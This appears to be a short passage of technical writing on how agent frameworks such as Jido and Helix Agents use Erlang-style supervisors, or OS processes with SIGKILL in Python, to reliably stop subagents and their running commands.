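### Supervision in agent frameworks

Elixir runs on Erlang's virtual machine, so an agent framework written in Elixir, such as Jido, can use supervisors directly. Elixir's *Supervisor behaviour* (version 1.20.2) includes the same choice between an immediate kill and a time limit in milliseconds.

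Erlang provides linked processes and supervisors, but each framework's developers decide how to use them. Before relying on a framework, a developer should check whether it starts every subagent under a supervisor and which restart type it uses. A practical test is to give a subagent a slow command, stop the subagent's supervisor, and check that both the subagent and the command have ended.

A parent agent in Helix Agents already waits for all its subagents to stop, as an Erlang supervisor does, but the framework relies on each subagent to check for the stop request.

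A runtime in another language can reproduce Erlang's unconditional kill by running each subagent as a separate operating-system process and sending `SIGKILL` if the process doesn't exit after a request to stop. This uses more memory than running the subagents as tasks in one Python program, but Python has no safe way to force one task to end without ending the whole program.
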